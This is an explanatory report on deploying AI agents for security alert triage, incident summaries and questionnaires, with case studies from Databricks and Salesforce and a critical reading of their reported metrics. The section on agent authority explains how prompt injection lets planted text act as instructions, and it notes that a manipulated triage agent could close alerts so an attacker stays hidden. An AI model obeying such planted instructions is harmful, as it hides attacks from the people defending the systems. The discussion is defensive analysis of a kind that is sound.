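# AI agents in security operations: alert triage, incident response, customer questions and supplier screening

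## What a security team does and what an AI agent changes

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to those it finds. Some organisations staff their own SOC and others pay a contractor to run one. Much of the daily work is reading alerts, which are messages from detection software warning that some recorded activity may be an attack. Most alerts concern harmless activity, but someone has to check them to find that out.

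Several companies now use AI agents in production for parts of this work, though the practice is new. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses and makes requests to other software until it reaches a result. In *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*, Muncaster (2026) reported a study by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, which found that AI was widely used but few security operations centres had built it into defined workflows.

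### One suspicious login

Suppose that at 03:12 on a Tuesday somebody signs in to a payroll clerk's account, with the correct password, from a country where the clerk has never worked. The sign-in service logs the time, account, network address and device. Under the definitions of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), this is so far only an event, meaning any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, April 2025), the third revision of NIST's incident response guide, Special Publication 800-61, lists login attempts as its first example of an event.

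A copy of the line goes to the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which stores the organisation's logs in searchable form and raises alerts. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), describes how a SIEM compares incoming logs with a baseline of normal activity and applies rules and filters to them. A rule might match any successful login from a new country on a new device. The clerk's login matches, so the SIEM raises an alert.

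The next step is triage, the first decision on an alert, when an analyst either closes it or passes it on for investigation. SOCs commonly divide their analysts into tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes tier 1 as handling triage, tier 2 as investigating incidents, and tier 3 as doing forensics and hunting for intruders. The tier 1 analyst on the night shift looks up the clerk's earlier logins and checks whether the clerk is travelling. If the clerk is on holiday in that country, the analyst closes the alert. In this case the clerk is not on holiday, and eight minutes after the login somebody created a rule that forwards the clerk's mail to an outside address. The analyst therefore escalates the case, passing it to a colleague who can investigate it.

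The tier 2 analyst now has to establish what happened, in what order, and how the intruder got the password. Nelson and colleagues also ask investigators to search for signs of the same intruder on other likely targets, and warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue unnoticed elsewhere. In this case the analyst finds a phishing message that reached eleven employees on Monday, two of whom entered their passwords.

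Containment stops an attack from spreading. The analyst ends the open sessions, disables both accounts, and would isolate a laptop from the network if the intruder had reached one. Eradication removes what the intruder left behind, such as the forwarding rule and the remaining copies of the phishing message. Then the team restores the accounts with new passwords, confirms that everything works normally, and writes an after-action report on the incident, the response and the lessons.

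Nelson and colleagues sort these steps into three functions: Detect (finding and analysing possible attacks), Respond (managing, investigating, containing and eradicating an incident) and Recover (restoring what it damaged). Three more functions, Govern, Identify and Protect, cover ongoing preparation. The previous edition, from 2012, showed incident response as a circle with review as its last phase. That suited a period when incidents were rare and a team could usually resolve one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues advise teams to share each lesson as soon as they learn it.

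Much of this work is regular enough to write down in advance as a playbook, a fixed sequence of response steps that staff can follow by hand or software can carry out. This software is called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), and many SOCs had it long before they had language models.

### How many alerts there are

The most careful public count of the alerts analysts face comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues. It uses 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022, obtained from the security operations center of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. In the later part of that period, about 25,000 alerts arrived each day. Automatic blocking handled 44.9% of them, which left about 13,764 a day for a team of nine. At one minute per alert, reading them would take 229 hours a day, which is more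 than the 216 hours nine people would have if they worked around the clock.

Only 0.01% of the alerts came from successful attacks, and 27% came from failed ones. Another 49% were what the researchers call benign triggers, meaning that the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate business reason. They could not determine the cause of the rest.

These numbers describe one research centre with an unusually open network, and they include only alerts from network monitoring, so the true total was higher. Newer figures are rougher. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI adoption in SOCs, notes that daily volume varies by orders of magnitude and that no standard benchmark exists. It cites a median of roughly 100 alerts a day, and reports from other organisations of well over ten thousand. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study done with the SOC of a large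 internet company, gives two different counts of the alerts left for people after filtering, thousands a day in the abstract and hundreds in the body. It also reports that an analyst needs 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert, so even a few hundred of those a day would be full-time work for several people.

Under such a load, analysts start to miss real incidents or respond to them late, which practitioners call alert fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues list the habits that come with it, including writing rules that suppress whole classes of alert and skimming by severity score. They also define an uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, but they rely on industry reports for evidence that backlogs are growing.

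The harm from delay is easier to document. In November 2021 an attacker got into a database server at the Illinois centre at 03:42, and the first alert came two minutes later. According to Yang and colleagues' reconstruction, an analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 07:11. By then the attacker had used it to scan and attack machines elsewhere.

### The agent loop

An agent starts with a goal, such as deciding whether the clerk's login was harmless. The model reads the alert and makes a tool call, which is a request to another system, such as a log search or an instruction to disable an account. It reads the text that comes back along with everything gathered so far, then either makes another call or stops and reports. For the clerk, the first call might fetch three months of earlier logins. If they included logins from the same country, the agent could stop there. They don't,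 so it checks the travel calendar, then looks up what the session did after the login and finds the forwarding rule.

A playbook for the same alert would run the same steps every time: look up the address, compare it with a list of known bad ones, message the clerk, and disable the account if the clerk doesn't reply within fifteen minutes. It can branch only where its author planned for it to, but it is predictable, and a team can test it before it runs. Language models are not predictable in this way, and Li and colleagues list inconsistency between runs as one of the obstacles to using them for forensic work.

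A chat assistant also differs from an agent, because the analyst pastes in the alert, reads the model's answer and decides what to look up next. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates systems that give a single response per prompt from systems that plan, act and revise over many steps. Google Cloud's *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI*, which is sales material for an agentic product, contrasts agents both with "pre-scripted playbooks" and with chatbots and summaries.

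The boundaries are less clear in practice, because designers often restrict what the model may choose. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes a system in which the model chooses up to four searches from a ready-made list, may write one database query of its own, and must add a keyword search with terms it selects. Some systems make a few tool calls in one pass and then decide. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate design from the iterative one, in which each result guides the next search.

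A case from Li and colleagues shows why the iteration can matter. An alert fired because a Python program had contacted a malicious address, but the log entry that should have recorded which script it was running was missing. Conventional tracing, which follows recorded links from each process to the one that started it, ended at an ordinary Windows process. Their agent instead read the text of the commands and found that somebody had renamed a document file into a script, which few playbooks would include a step to check. It then traced that file to a downloaded archive and the archive to its source.

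### What the agent may do

How much an agent plans for itself is separate from how much its owner permits it to do. Lazer and colleagues rank systems mainly by planning, on a scale from fixed responses to continuous planning and learning. For a security team, permission matters at least as much, and it has roughly four levels. An agent may summarise an alert for a person, who decides what to do. It may recommend a verdict or an action, which a person accepts or rejects. It may close a case on its own verdict. Or it may change a system, for example by disabling the clerk's account.

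Letting an agent close alerts, rather than only make recommendations, adds more risk than it may appear to. A closed alert may receive no further review, as Tsegai and colleagues point out, so an attack behind it can proceed undetected. A needless escalation takes some of an analyst's time, but the mistake is then discovered. Mistakes at the fourth level are visible but can do immediate damage. ASD's ACSC likewise warns that ordinary SOAR software may isolate the wrong system and disrupt a service if it mistakes normal behaviour for an incident. These mistakes are still easier to notice than a wrongly closed alert, because a clerk whose account an agent wrongly disables will phone the help desk.

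A team can add an approval gate to the fourth level, which makes the agent wait for a person before it acts. Even if the agent prepares the whole change, it is then in effect only recommending it. Automatic action without a gate is older than AI agents. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting security software automatically quarantine malware or isolate a compromised machine, provided incident handlers can also choose these measures manually.

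An agent's authority also determines how much damage an attack on it can do. In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that this works because current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. On his account, the worst outcome is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. An attacker could do much less with an agent that can only search logs than with one that can disable accounts.

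### Customers' questions and suppliers' answers

Security teams also do repetitive work outside the alert queue. They answer customers' questions about how the company protects their data, such as whether it encrypts backups, who can read customer records, and how soon it reports a breach. Customers often ask the same question in different words.

The company asks its own suppliers the same things. Before or during a contract, it sends them a list of security questions, called a supplier questionnaire, and reads the replies alongside evidence such as a SOC 2 report, which is an auditor's report on a company's security controls. (The "SOC" in SOC 2 does not stand for security operations center, though the Illinois team is a SOC and also holds a SOC 2 certification.) Under NIST's framework, as Nelson and colleagues describe it, a company should carry out due diligence before a supplier relationship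 begins and monitor the supplier's risks throughout it.

An agent that handles customer questions or supplier screening reads documents, while a triage agent reads logs, but the security team still has to decide how much authority to give it. Drafting a reply for a colleague to check requires much less authority than sending it to the customer, and flagging a supplier's weak answer requires less than approving the contract.

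### Scoring an agent's decisions

A false positive is an alert on harmless activity, whether the rule was faulty or correctly matched something legitimate. A missed attack is a real attack whose alert a person or agent closed as harmless. When attacks are rare, scoring a triage agent by how often it agrees with a good analyst is badly misleading.

Take 10,000 alerts of which 50 are real attacks. An agent that closes every one of them agrees with a perfect analyst on the 9,950 harmless alerts, a score of 99.5%, and misses all 50 attacks. Two other measures expose it. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks. Recall is the share of real attacks that the agent escalated. Compare a second agent that escalates 240 alerts, 40 of them real:

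| | Closes every alert | Escalates 240 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a perfect analyst | 99.5% | 97.9% |
| Missed attacks | 50 | 10 |
| False positives escalated | 0 | 200 |
| Precision | undefined (0 of 0) | 16.7% (40 of 240) |
| Recall | 0% (0 of 50) | 80% (40 of 50) |

The second agent scores lower on agreement but is plainly more useful. Its precision may seem poor, since five of every six cases it escalates are harmless, but it judged 98% of the harmless alerts correctly. Its precision is low because attacks are rare. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) credits the underlying arithmetic to Axelsson, who had shown that when intrusions are very rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. At the Illinois centre's rate of 0.01%, of 10,000 alerts, about one would belong to a successful attack, and an agent with the same error rates would still escalate some 200 harmless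 ones.

An agent's recall on alerts can also differ from the share of attacks it catches. The example treats each real alert as a separate attack, but the 2021 break-in at Illinois set off 1,101 alerts, and an agent could have dismissed most of them and still caught the intruder. Other attacks set off no alerts. Of the eleven successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with the alert records, four were undetectable from the network alerts, so an agent with perfect recall on that queue would still have missed them.

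## Choosing a first task: low-severity alerts at Databricks

Google's security engineers were used to software that followed steps somebody had planned, and they hesitated over agents that would plan their own. *How Google Does It* (Chuvakin and Swierad, 2025) describes how the company built up their trust. Google first added a chat assistant to the security tools the engineers already had, so they could ask it about security data and learn how it behaved. The first agents also had modest jobs. They summarized complicated security tickets as who did what, when, where, why and how, and they explained unfamiliar code so that an engineer could judge whether it was malicious. A person can check these answers against the ticket or the code, and a bad summary has no effect until somebody acts on it.

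Google also asked whether a task was a real bottleneck. Chuvakin and Swierad give the example of detection, where a team that writes more rules gains little if nobody can keep up with the extra alerts. Google therefore looked at how agents could help people prioritise and investigate alerts. It also chose tasks for which it could collect enough good examples of the work done properly. Without those, Chuvakin and Swierad write, a task is "not the right starting point". They publish no results for these early uses, so the article offers little evidence of how well Google's choices turned out.

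Government advice gives more weight to risk. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and to expand an agent's access and independence in phases. They also suggest considering alternatives to agents for repetitive work, since dropping a low-value process may be less risky than automating it with an agent.

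### The alerts nobody had time for

Databricks sells a platform for storing and analysing large amounts of data, and it keeps its own security logs there. *Scaling Security Alert Triage With Specialized Agents on Databricks* (Shapton, Hanify and Pezzino, published by the company in July 2026) reports that Databricks' analysts concentrated on high- and medium-severity alerts because the low-severity ones were numerous and unreliable. The company chose to automate the reading of low-severity alerts rather than hire more analysts, or raise the thresholds for alerts and accept blind spots.

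Other teams have the same backlog. The SANS Institute reports from its 2025 survey that nearly half of all alerts go completely uninvestigated.

Leaving low-severity alerts unread has become riskier. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the incidents that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated in 2025. Increasingly, one criminal group breaks in with a low-key technique, such as a malicious advertisement, and passes the access to another, which may deploy ransomware. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher therefore advises teams to treat routine malware alerts as early signs of a second, more serious intrusion, but a team can't do this if it reads those alerts only when it has time to spare.

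### From one prompt to 17 agents

Databricks first tried a simple version that put all the relevant data about an alert into a single prompt and used a language model to decide whether to escalate it. The model escalated half of the alerts, far too many to be useful. Shapton and colleagues attribute this to missing context. A general model has information about what attacks look like, but not about what is normal for a particular source of alerts at Databricks. Thousands of file reads in an hour could be routine for a backup service but alarming for a payroll clerk.

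The team rebuilt the system around 17 agents, each handling one source of alerts, such as a security tool on employees' laptops or the activity log of a cloud service. A single source can produce dozens of kinds of alert. Elastic, which makes search and security software, made a similar change. Its security team started with one triage agent, which handled workstation alerts well, where investigations follow a consistent pattern. Logs from online services needed a more specialised method, so the team switched to a separate agent for each domain.

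Suppose an account at Databricks reads an unusual number of files from cloud storage and sets off a low-severity alert. Fixed filters, written in ordinary code, first compare the alert's title and other fields with patterns the team already knows to be harmless, such as a trusted network address or an administrator doing routine housekeeping. If one matches, the filter settles the alert without sending it to a model. Filters settle between 30% and 95% of alerts, depending on the source. They cost little to run and are predictable, but each one relies on an assumption about who can be trusted, and an intruder who had taken over an administrator's account might fit the harmless pattern.

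If no filter matches, the agent gathers context before the model sees the alert. It fetches the last six months of alerts about the same user, along with related activity. Shapton and colleagues attribute their biggest improvements to such context, including the usual false positive rate for each type of alert, but they don't report how much each addition contributed. In several cases, an agent escalated an alert that was weak by itself because it was the third or fourth suspicious sign from one person. Past alerts can't always help, since over half of the alerts in Li and colleagues' sample from a large internet company were first-time occurrences with no precedent to guide an analyst.

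The alert's title then determines which instructions the model receives. For the storage alert, they would cover how to recognise somebody exploring what an account has permission to do. An alert with no dedicated instructions gets a generic set. Some alerts need only one call to the model, so the "agent" does not work in a loop. On others, the model decides whether to fetch raw audit logs, related alerts from other sources or the user's login history.

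Narrow, step-by-step instructions consistently did better than broad ones, and open-ended instructions produced more false positives. That may depend on the task. Luft (2026), in *Agentic alert triage works. Anthropic and Databricks published the staffing bill*, points out that the AI developer Anthropic favoured open-ended investigation in its own system. (Luft is a co-founder of LimaCharlie, which sells a competing product.)

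When an alert contains a suspicious network address or domain, the triage agent can consult a separate threat intelligence agent. That agent searches information about known attackers and reports whether the address or domain is malicious, benign or unknown. An address alone is weak evidence, but if attackers used it to control malware within the past two weeks, the triage agent has a strong reason to escalate.

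Finally, the model writes an analysis and chooses whether to escalate, monitor or close the alert. An escalated alert becomes a ticket, and an analyst reads the original alert and the agent's analysis before deciding what to do. If the analyst disagrees with the escalation, the ticket gets a false positive label, which the team uses to tune the agent. Monitored alerts don't become tickets, but Shapton and colleagues don't explain what monitoring involves.

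Calls to a model cost money, so the team set several limits. Each alert has a budget of tool calls, which stops an agent from searching indefinitely. The system adds up the estimated cost of each batch of alerts, stops when the total reaches a set amount, and records the remaining alerts as skipped. A daily cap limits how many alerts it handles. These limits are most likely to take effect during a sudden burst of alerts, like the one the 2021 break-in at the Illinois centre caused.

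### What the agents escalated

When Databricks published its account, the agents had triaged over 18,000 alerts and escalated 3.2% of them, or roughly 580. At the first version's escalation rate, analysts would have received about 9,000. The median alert took 10.5 seconds to triage, less than the 22 seconds Kutscher gives for a hand-off between attackers, but escalated alerts then wait for a person, so the full response takes longer.

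The agents set aside about 97% of the low-severity alerts before analysts saw any. This low escalation rate proves little by itself, because an agent that closed everything would have a rate of zero. However, the low-severity alerts they escalated were about ten times as likely to be real as the alerts marked high or medium, which is evidence that the agents can pick out alerts worth reading. The comparison doesn't show that low-severity alerts are more dangerous than the others or that the severity labels are wrong, because the description doesn't mention any agent sorting the high and medium alerts.

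Databricks publishes neither of the two rates behind the comparison. Since no rate can exceed 100%, at most about one in ten of the high and medium alerts can have been real. If one in fifty was real, then so were about one in five of the agents' escalations, or about 115 of the 580. If only one in two hundred was, the agents found about 29. Either number might justify the system, but analysts would read about five tickets for each real alert in the first case and twenty in the second. Analysts label only the escalated alerts, so the company can't tell from these labels how many attacks the agents missed.

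Shapton and colleagues also report that the false positive rate of one alert source fell from 72% to 3.4%. Agents identified 22 domains that were suspicious, malicious or parked (registered but unused), and caught a user who had downloaded and run cracked software (altered to get around its licence). Databricks selected these successes and has a commercial interest in them, because it offers its own agentic SIEM, Lakewatch, and bought the security company Panther to strengthen it.

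### Hashes and random names

The models also invented details when they dealt with hashes, random subdomains and machine-generated file names. A hash is a string of letters and digits computed from a file's contents. Analysts use it to identify the file, so a single wrong character makes it useless. Shapton and colleagues don't say how often the models made these errors, but they explain that language has patterns a model can learn, while a hash is designed to have none. Their agents therefore use tool calls to get exact values from authoritative sources, and use the model to reason about those values.

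Their explanation is probably too broad. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random strings almost perfectly but had trouble with long runs of the same letter, where they often stopped too early or carried on too long.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight smaller models on tasks such as counting characters, using both English text and random strings. The kind of text made a significant difference in only 25 of 197 comparisons, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. Language models read text in chunks called tokens. These averaged 3.2 characters for English and 1.9 for random strings, so the individual characters of a random string are less hidden from the model.

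Neither experiment used hashes or security tasks, but they suggest that a model can usually repeat a hash it has just been given, and that the danger is in asking it to supply one from memory. Fetching the hash with a tool call avoids relying on the model's memory.

Ordinary software is also better for some other exact operations. When Larni and colleagues asked eight models for the text between two numbered positions in a long document, the best model was right less than 7% of the time. When the task was to count the single-character changes that turn one string into another, one model was right 89% of the time and the rest 43% or less. That count is useful for spotting look-alike domain names, and a short conventional program gets it right every time.

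### Hours saved and coverage gained

Databricks also reports that the agents saved over 6,500 analyst hours in their first 30 days, but it doesn't explain how it calculated this figure. If the 18,000 alerts cover the same 30 days, that is about 22 minutes saved per alert (6,500 hours × 60 ÷ 18,000).

That is a long time for a low-severity alert. *From Hype to ROI* assumes ten minutes of work, with two for triage, five for analysis and three for documentation. These values come from operational experience and were reviewed by senior practitioners, because there is no standard way to measure the effort. In Li and colleagues' study, analysts took only 10 to 20 minutes even on high-severity alerts. The only higher estimate comes from Google, which is promoting its own triage agent. Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026) write in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations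 agents* that the agent has investigated over five million alerts and cut "a typical 30-minute manual analysis" to 60 seconds.

| Source of the estimate | Minutes per alert | Hours for 18,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| *From Hype to ROI*, low severity | 10 | 3,000 |
| Li and colleagues, high severity | 10–20 | 3,000–6,000 |
| Shapton and colleagues, implied by their figures | 22 | 6,500 |
| Ramsey and Chakravarty, "typical" alert | 30 | 9,000 |

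The two Databricks figures may not count the same alerts. The 18,000 may include only alerts that reached a model, while the 6,500 hours also includes alerts that the filters settled. The median of 10.5 seconds gives this some support, because filters act instantly and the median would be close to zero if they had settled most of the 18,000. At ten minutes each, 6,500 hours would correspond to 39,000 alerts. Filters would have settled a little over half of these, which is well within the range Databricks reports for them. More than half of the saving would then come from fixed rules, which need no language model. If the 18,000 instead covers more than 30 days, the implied time per alert rises above 22 minutes and becomes harder to believe.

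A larger problem is that people mostly weren't doing this work. At 160 hours a month each, 6,500 hours is the work of about 40 full-time analysts. Nothing in Databricks's account suggests that it had 40 people reading low-severity alerts, or that anybody moved to other duties when the agents took over. The figure is better understood as an estimate of the time people would have needed to read every alert.

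The Databricks system mainly adds coverage, meaning work that previously did not get done, rather than saving hours that people used to spend on a task. Chuvakin and Swierad describe a similar distinction at Google, which measures separately whether agents remove repetitive work and whether they close gaps that the company could not address before.

It may even have given the analysts more work. If the roughly 580 escalations arrived over 30 days, that is about 19 extra tickets a day. At 10 to 20 minutes each, they would take about 100 to 190 hours in total. Engineers also had to build the 17 agents and their shared software, and must keep adjusting them as the company changes. Luft stresses this engineering work because his company sells a way to avoid it, but the components he lists all appear in Databricks's description.

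The gain in coverage is still large. Databricks reports that its agents now review every low-severity alert, whereas analysts previously reviewed them only when they had time. For many alerts, however, "review" means that a fixed filter recognised a harmless pattern. Coverage is also complete only while the system stays within its spending limits, because it skips any alerts that remain once it reaches them.

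### Why the task suited agents

The large number of alerts helped to justify the effort. Writing separate instructions for each kind of alert makes sense when the same kinds return every day, but much less sense for an investigation that happens twice a year. With so many past alerts, the team can also work out how often each type is false.

Mistakes also did little harm. A needless escalation took perhaps a quarter of an hour of an analyst's time, and nobody would usually have read a wrongly closed alert anyway. An agent that catches some of the attacks in a neglected queue is an improvement even if it misses others, provided that analysts don't start to treat the closed alerts as safe. In the high-severity queue, the same agent would replace people who do read the alerts, and they might have caught any attack it missed.

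The agents also could not change the systems they were watching, so a mistaken verdict could not interrupt anyone's work. But they could close alerts without an analyst's approval, so an attacker who manipulated an agent might be able to stay hidden. The software that all 17 agents share includes prompt injection detection, but Databricks reports no results for it.

Finally, the analysts' normal work on this task produced known answers. Each time an analyst confirms or rejects an escalation, the system stores the verdict with a record of what the agent read and did. The team can then test a new prompt on these past cases before using it. This only partly meets Google's requirement for good examples. With verdicts on escalated alerts alone, Databricks can check whether a new prompt would reduce needless escalations, but not whether it would catch attacks in alerts that the agent closed under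 the old prompt.

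## Incident summaries and alert triage at Salesforce

Salesforce sells software for managing customer relationships and Agentforce, a platform for building AI agents that its own security teams also use. In the KBKAST interview *Building Secure Foundations for Agentic AI* (2025), Prashant Vadlamudi, the company's senior vice president of product security, explains that the teams looked for manual, repetitive tasks that took up people's time and built agents for them. The first use Salesforce described in detail was work its analysts already did, whereas Databricks had started with alerts that nobody had time to read.

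### Catching up the next shift

Incidents often last longer than a shift, so the people who take over need to know what has happened. At Salesforce, they used to rely on notes from colleagues, extra meetings and searches through several systems. In *Meet the AI Agents Augmenting Salesforce Security Teams* (30 April 2025), Salesforce announced that incoming staff could now ask an agent to summarise the status of any incident. The agent also suggests next steps, based on the case description and attached background data, and evaluates how well the team handled the incident.

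By then the incident response team's agents had run more than 44,000 prompts and, by the company's count, saved more than 3,000 hours. That is about four minutes a prompt (3,000 × 60 ÷ 44,000), which is believable for a question that someone would otherwise answer by searching a ticket or messaging a colleague. People did this work before the agents, so these hours are more likely to be a true saving than most of Databricks's 6,500 hours.

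Salesforce doesn't explain how it calculated the total or what period it covers. An analyst might send five prompts about one incident, and some prompts may run automatically with nobody waiting for the answer. Salesforce also doesn't say whether it subtracted the time people spend checking the answers. One minute of checking per prompt would take about 730 hours, a quarter of the saving.

The announcement gives no error rate for the summaries either. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. In the payroll clerk's case, a summary could correctly report that the team had disabled both accounts but leave out that nobody had yet removed the forwarding rule. The analyst who takes over would have trouble noticing the omission because they weren't there for the earlier work.

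### How SATA triages an alert

Mor Levi, who runs detection and response at Salesforce, describes a more ambitious system, the Security Alerts Triage Agent (SATA), in *How Salesforce Built an AI Security Agent for Autonomous Threat Triage* (May 2026). Salesforce receives several hundred alerts each day. SATA now reads them first, and analysts concentrate on the cases it ranks highest.

The order of adoption is not entirely clear. The episode notes for the Detection at Scale podcast *Salesforce's Mor Levi on Transforming Security Operations with AI Agents* (February 2025) already credit the team with "90% automation in initial case triage". The notes don't define the 90%, which could refer to an early form of SATA or to the suggested next steps that Salesforce announced two months later.

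The team found that its case-management system often held too little information for a good decision. An analyst would also search the logs and read the internal guidance for that kind of alert. But the raw logs were too large to give to a model, and fetching them caused delays or timeouts. Salesforce already had SOAR software that could run prepared searches, so the team connected SATA to it. SATA identifies the data it needs, and an existing workflow fetches only that. For the payroll clerk's login, it might request the account's logins over the past three months and its activity in the hour after the alert, and receive a few dozen lines instead of the whole sign-in log.

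This design reuses automation the team has already tested, but it may limit what the agent can find. If nobody has written a workflow that retrieves mail rules, SATA might never find the forwarding rule. Levi doesn't mention whether SATA can also write its own searches.

Several agents then review the same case from different perspectives. How much this helps depends on whether they make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two reviewers both accept the same false claim, such as "this alert is harmless" when it is not:

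p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the reviewers' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one reviewer passes 10% of real attacks as harmless and the other passes 5%. If their errors are independent, both miss 5 in 1,000 attacks. If the second reviewer errs only where the first does, both miss 50 in 1,000. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the written answers of pairs of models judging true-or-false claims. With that correlation, both reviewers would miss about 21 in 1,000 attacks, about four times as many as if their errors were independent.

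Using models from different companies doesn't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, and the overlap was greater among more accurate models. Tsegai and colleagues found that agents reviewing their own verdicts in the same context introduced more errors than they fixed, while a separate challenger and judge helped. Levi doesn't specify whether SATA's reviewers use the same model, see one another's conclusions, or have a rule for settling disagreements.

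### What 95% agreement leaves open

Before relying on SATA in production, the team ran it on historical cases, and its decisions matched the analysts' roughly 95% of the time. Levi doesn't say how many cases there were or how many were real attacks. Without the second figure, the result is hard to interpret, since an agent that closed everything in the earlier example of 10,000 alerts scored 99.5%.

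A test on real data illustrates the same point. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, gave several models 1,000 detections labelled by analysts at a SOC working with the security company CrowdStrike. Claude Opus 4.6, with no extra training, recognised 97.2% of the benign detections but only 47.0% of the malicious ones. Its overall accuracy was only 66.6% because about six in ten detections in the sample were malicious. If only 2% of alerts in a queue were real attacks, a model with the same two rates would agree with the analysts 96% of the time but still close more than half of the attacks. Claude read only the detection record and could not search logs, so these results don't show how well SATA performs, but SATA's agreement figure can't rule out a miss rate that high.

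The other 5% could be false alarms, missed attacks or a mix of both. If 40 of 1,000 cases are attacks, an agent would agree with a perfect analyst 95% of the time whether it escalated all 40 attacks and 50 harmless cases, or closed all 40 attacks and escalated 10 harmless cases. The team used the comparison to look for gaps, so it has presumably read the disagreements, but it hasn't published a breakdown.

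Analysts also make mistakes. If they were wrong in 2% of the historical cases, an agent that agreed with them 95% of the time could have been right in anywhere from 93% of cases, if it repeated all their mistakes, to 97%, if it avoided them all. SATA may well have repeated some of them, because the team modelled its logic on experienced analysts. An attack that both the analyst and SATA closed would count as agreement. It would also help to know how often two Salesforce analysts agree on the same cases, since 95% might be better or worse than that.

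### What a confidence score must satisfy

SATA attaches a confidence score to every decision. Cases with lower scores stay with people, and those with higher scores "move faster". Levi doesn't say whether this includes closing a case that no person has read, although the team's spot checks of "automated outcomes" suggest that it sometimes does. Salesforce also hasn't published the cut-off or how the score is calculated.

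If a team routes cases by such a score, the score should be calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the verdicts are right. For example, about 90% of the verdicts scored 0.9 should be right. Calibration alone isn't enough, however. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a score can be perfectly calibrated and still give no information about which predictions are more likely to be correct.

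Suppose an agent recommends closing 1,000 cases, and 50 of them are real attacks. If it gives every case a confidence score of 0.95, the scores are calibrated but don't help decide which cases people should review. A better agent might give 0.99 to 800 of the cases, including 8 attacks, and 0.79 to the other 200, including 42 attacks. These scores are also calibrated, and they show which cases are riskier to close. If people review the 200, 8 attacks are closed without review instead of 50. If an overconfident agent gave all 1,000 cases a score of 0.99, all 50 attacks would be closed without review.

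The team also has to check closures separately from escalations. If an agent is right about all 500 of its escalations but only 450 of its 500 closures, it is right 95% of the time overall, yet one in ten of the cases it closes is an attack. Where attacks are rare, even very high accuracy on closures can be misleading, so the team needs to know both how often the agent's confident closures are right and what share of all real attacks they include.

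Language models don't produce such scores reliably when asked how sure they are. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was consistently higher than their success rate, though still useful for ranking answers. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, systematically make agents overconfident. This may also affect SATA, which depends on evidence it retrieves from logs.

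Raising the confidence cut-off helps only if the model's confidence scores vary. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested this in a simulated company. One model closed any alert it classified as benign with a confidence of at least 0.7, which removed 17 of 39 detected attacks from the analysts' queue. A stricter rule, which required a confidence of 0.9 and also a risk score below 0.9, recovered 6 of the 17 but added 4.6 false positives a day. The confidence requirement had no effect on a smaller model that Canale had trained on example answers, because every example gave a confidence of 0.9 and the model therefore always output 0.9.

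Khanna and colleagues trained a second model to estimate whether the first model's verdict was right, based on the detection, the verdict and the first model's reasoning. An untrained model in the same role gave nearly every case about the same score, so no cut-off was strict enough to be useful. Analysts had said they would accept automatic closing if 98% of the closed detections were benign. The researchers found a cut-off that achieved 98.0% on two weeks of data, but it achieved only 90.8% on the following week's data. At that rate, about 92 of every 1,000 closed detections would have been malicious, instead of the expected 20. A team therefore has to keep checking a score after calibrating it, and Levi doesn't mention any rechecking of SATA's scores beyond the spot checks.

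### Testing an agent whose answers vary

Another Salesforce team, which builds a product for customers called Security Center, has published more about its testing. Salesforce sells Security Center with an agent that flags irregularities and triages incidents for human review. In *How Agentforce-Powered AI Security Workflows Accelerate Incident Response* (August 2026), Taylor explains why ordinary software tests didn't suit this agent. A test normally compares a program's output with the expected output, but the agent may word its answer differently each time it gets the same question.

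The team instead feeds the agent large collections of simulated customer conversations, and other language models grade its replies on whether they are accurate and achieve what the investigation needed, regardless of wording. For example, a simulated customer might ask whether anyone has exported an unusual amount of data, and any reply that named the right account and suggested a sensible next step would pass. According to Taylor, this raised the number of tests the team can run by roughly 10 to 20 times, though that figure doesn't measure how many faults the tests find.

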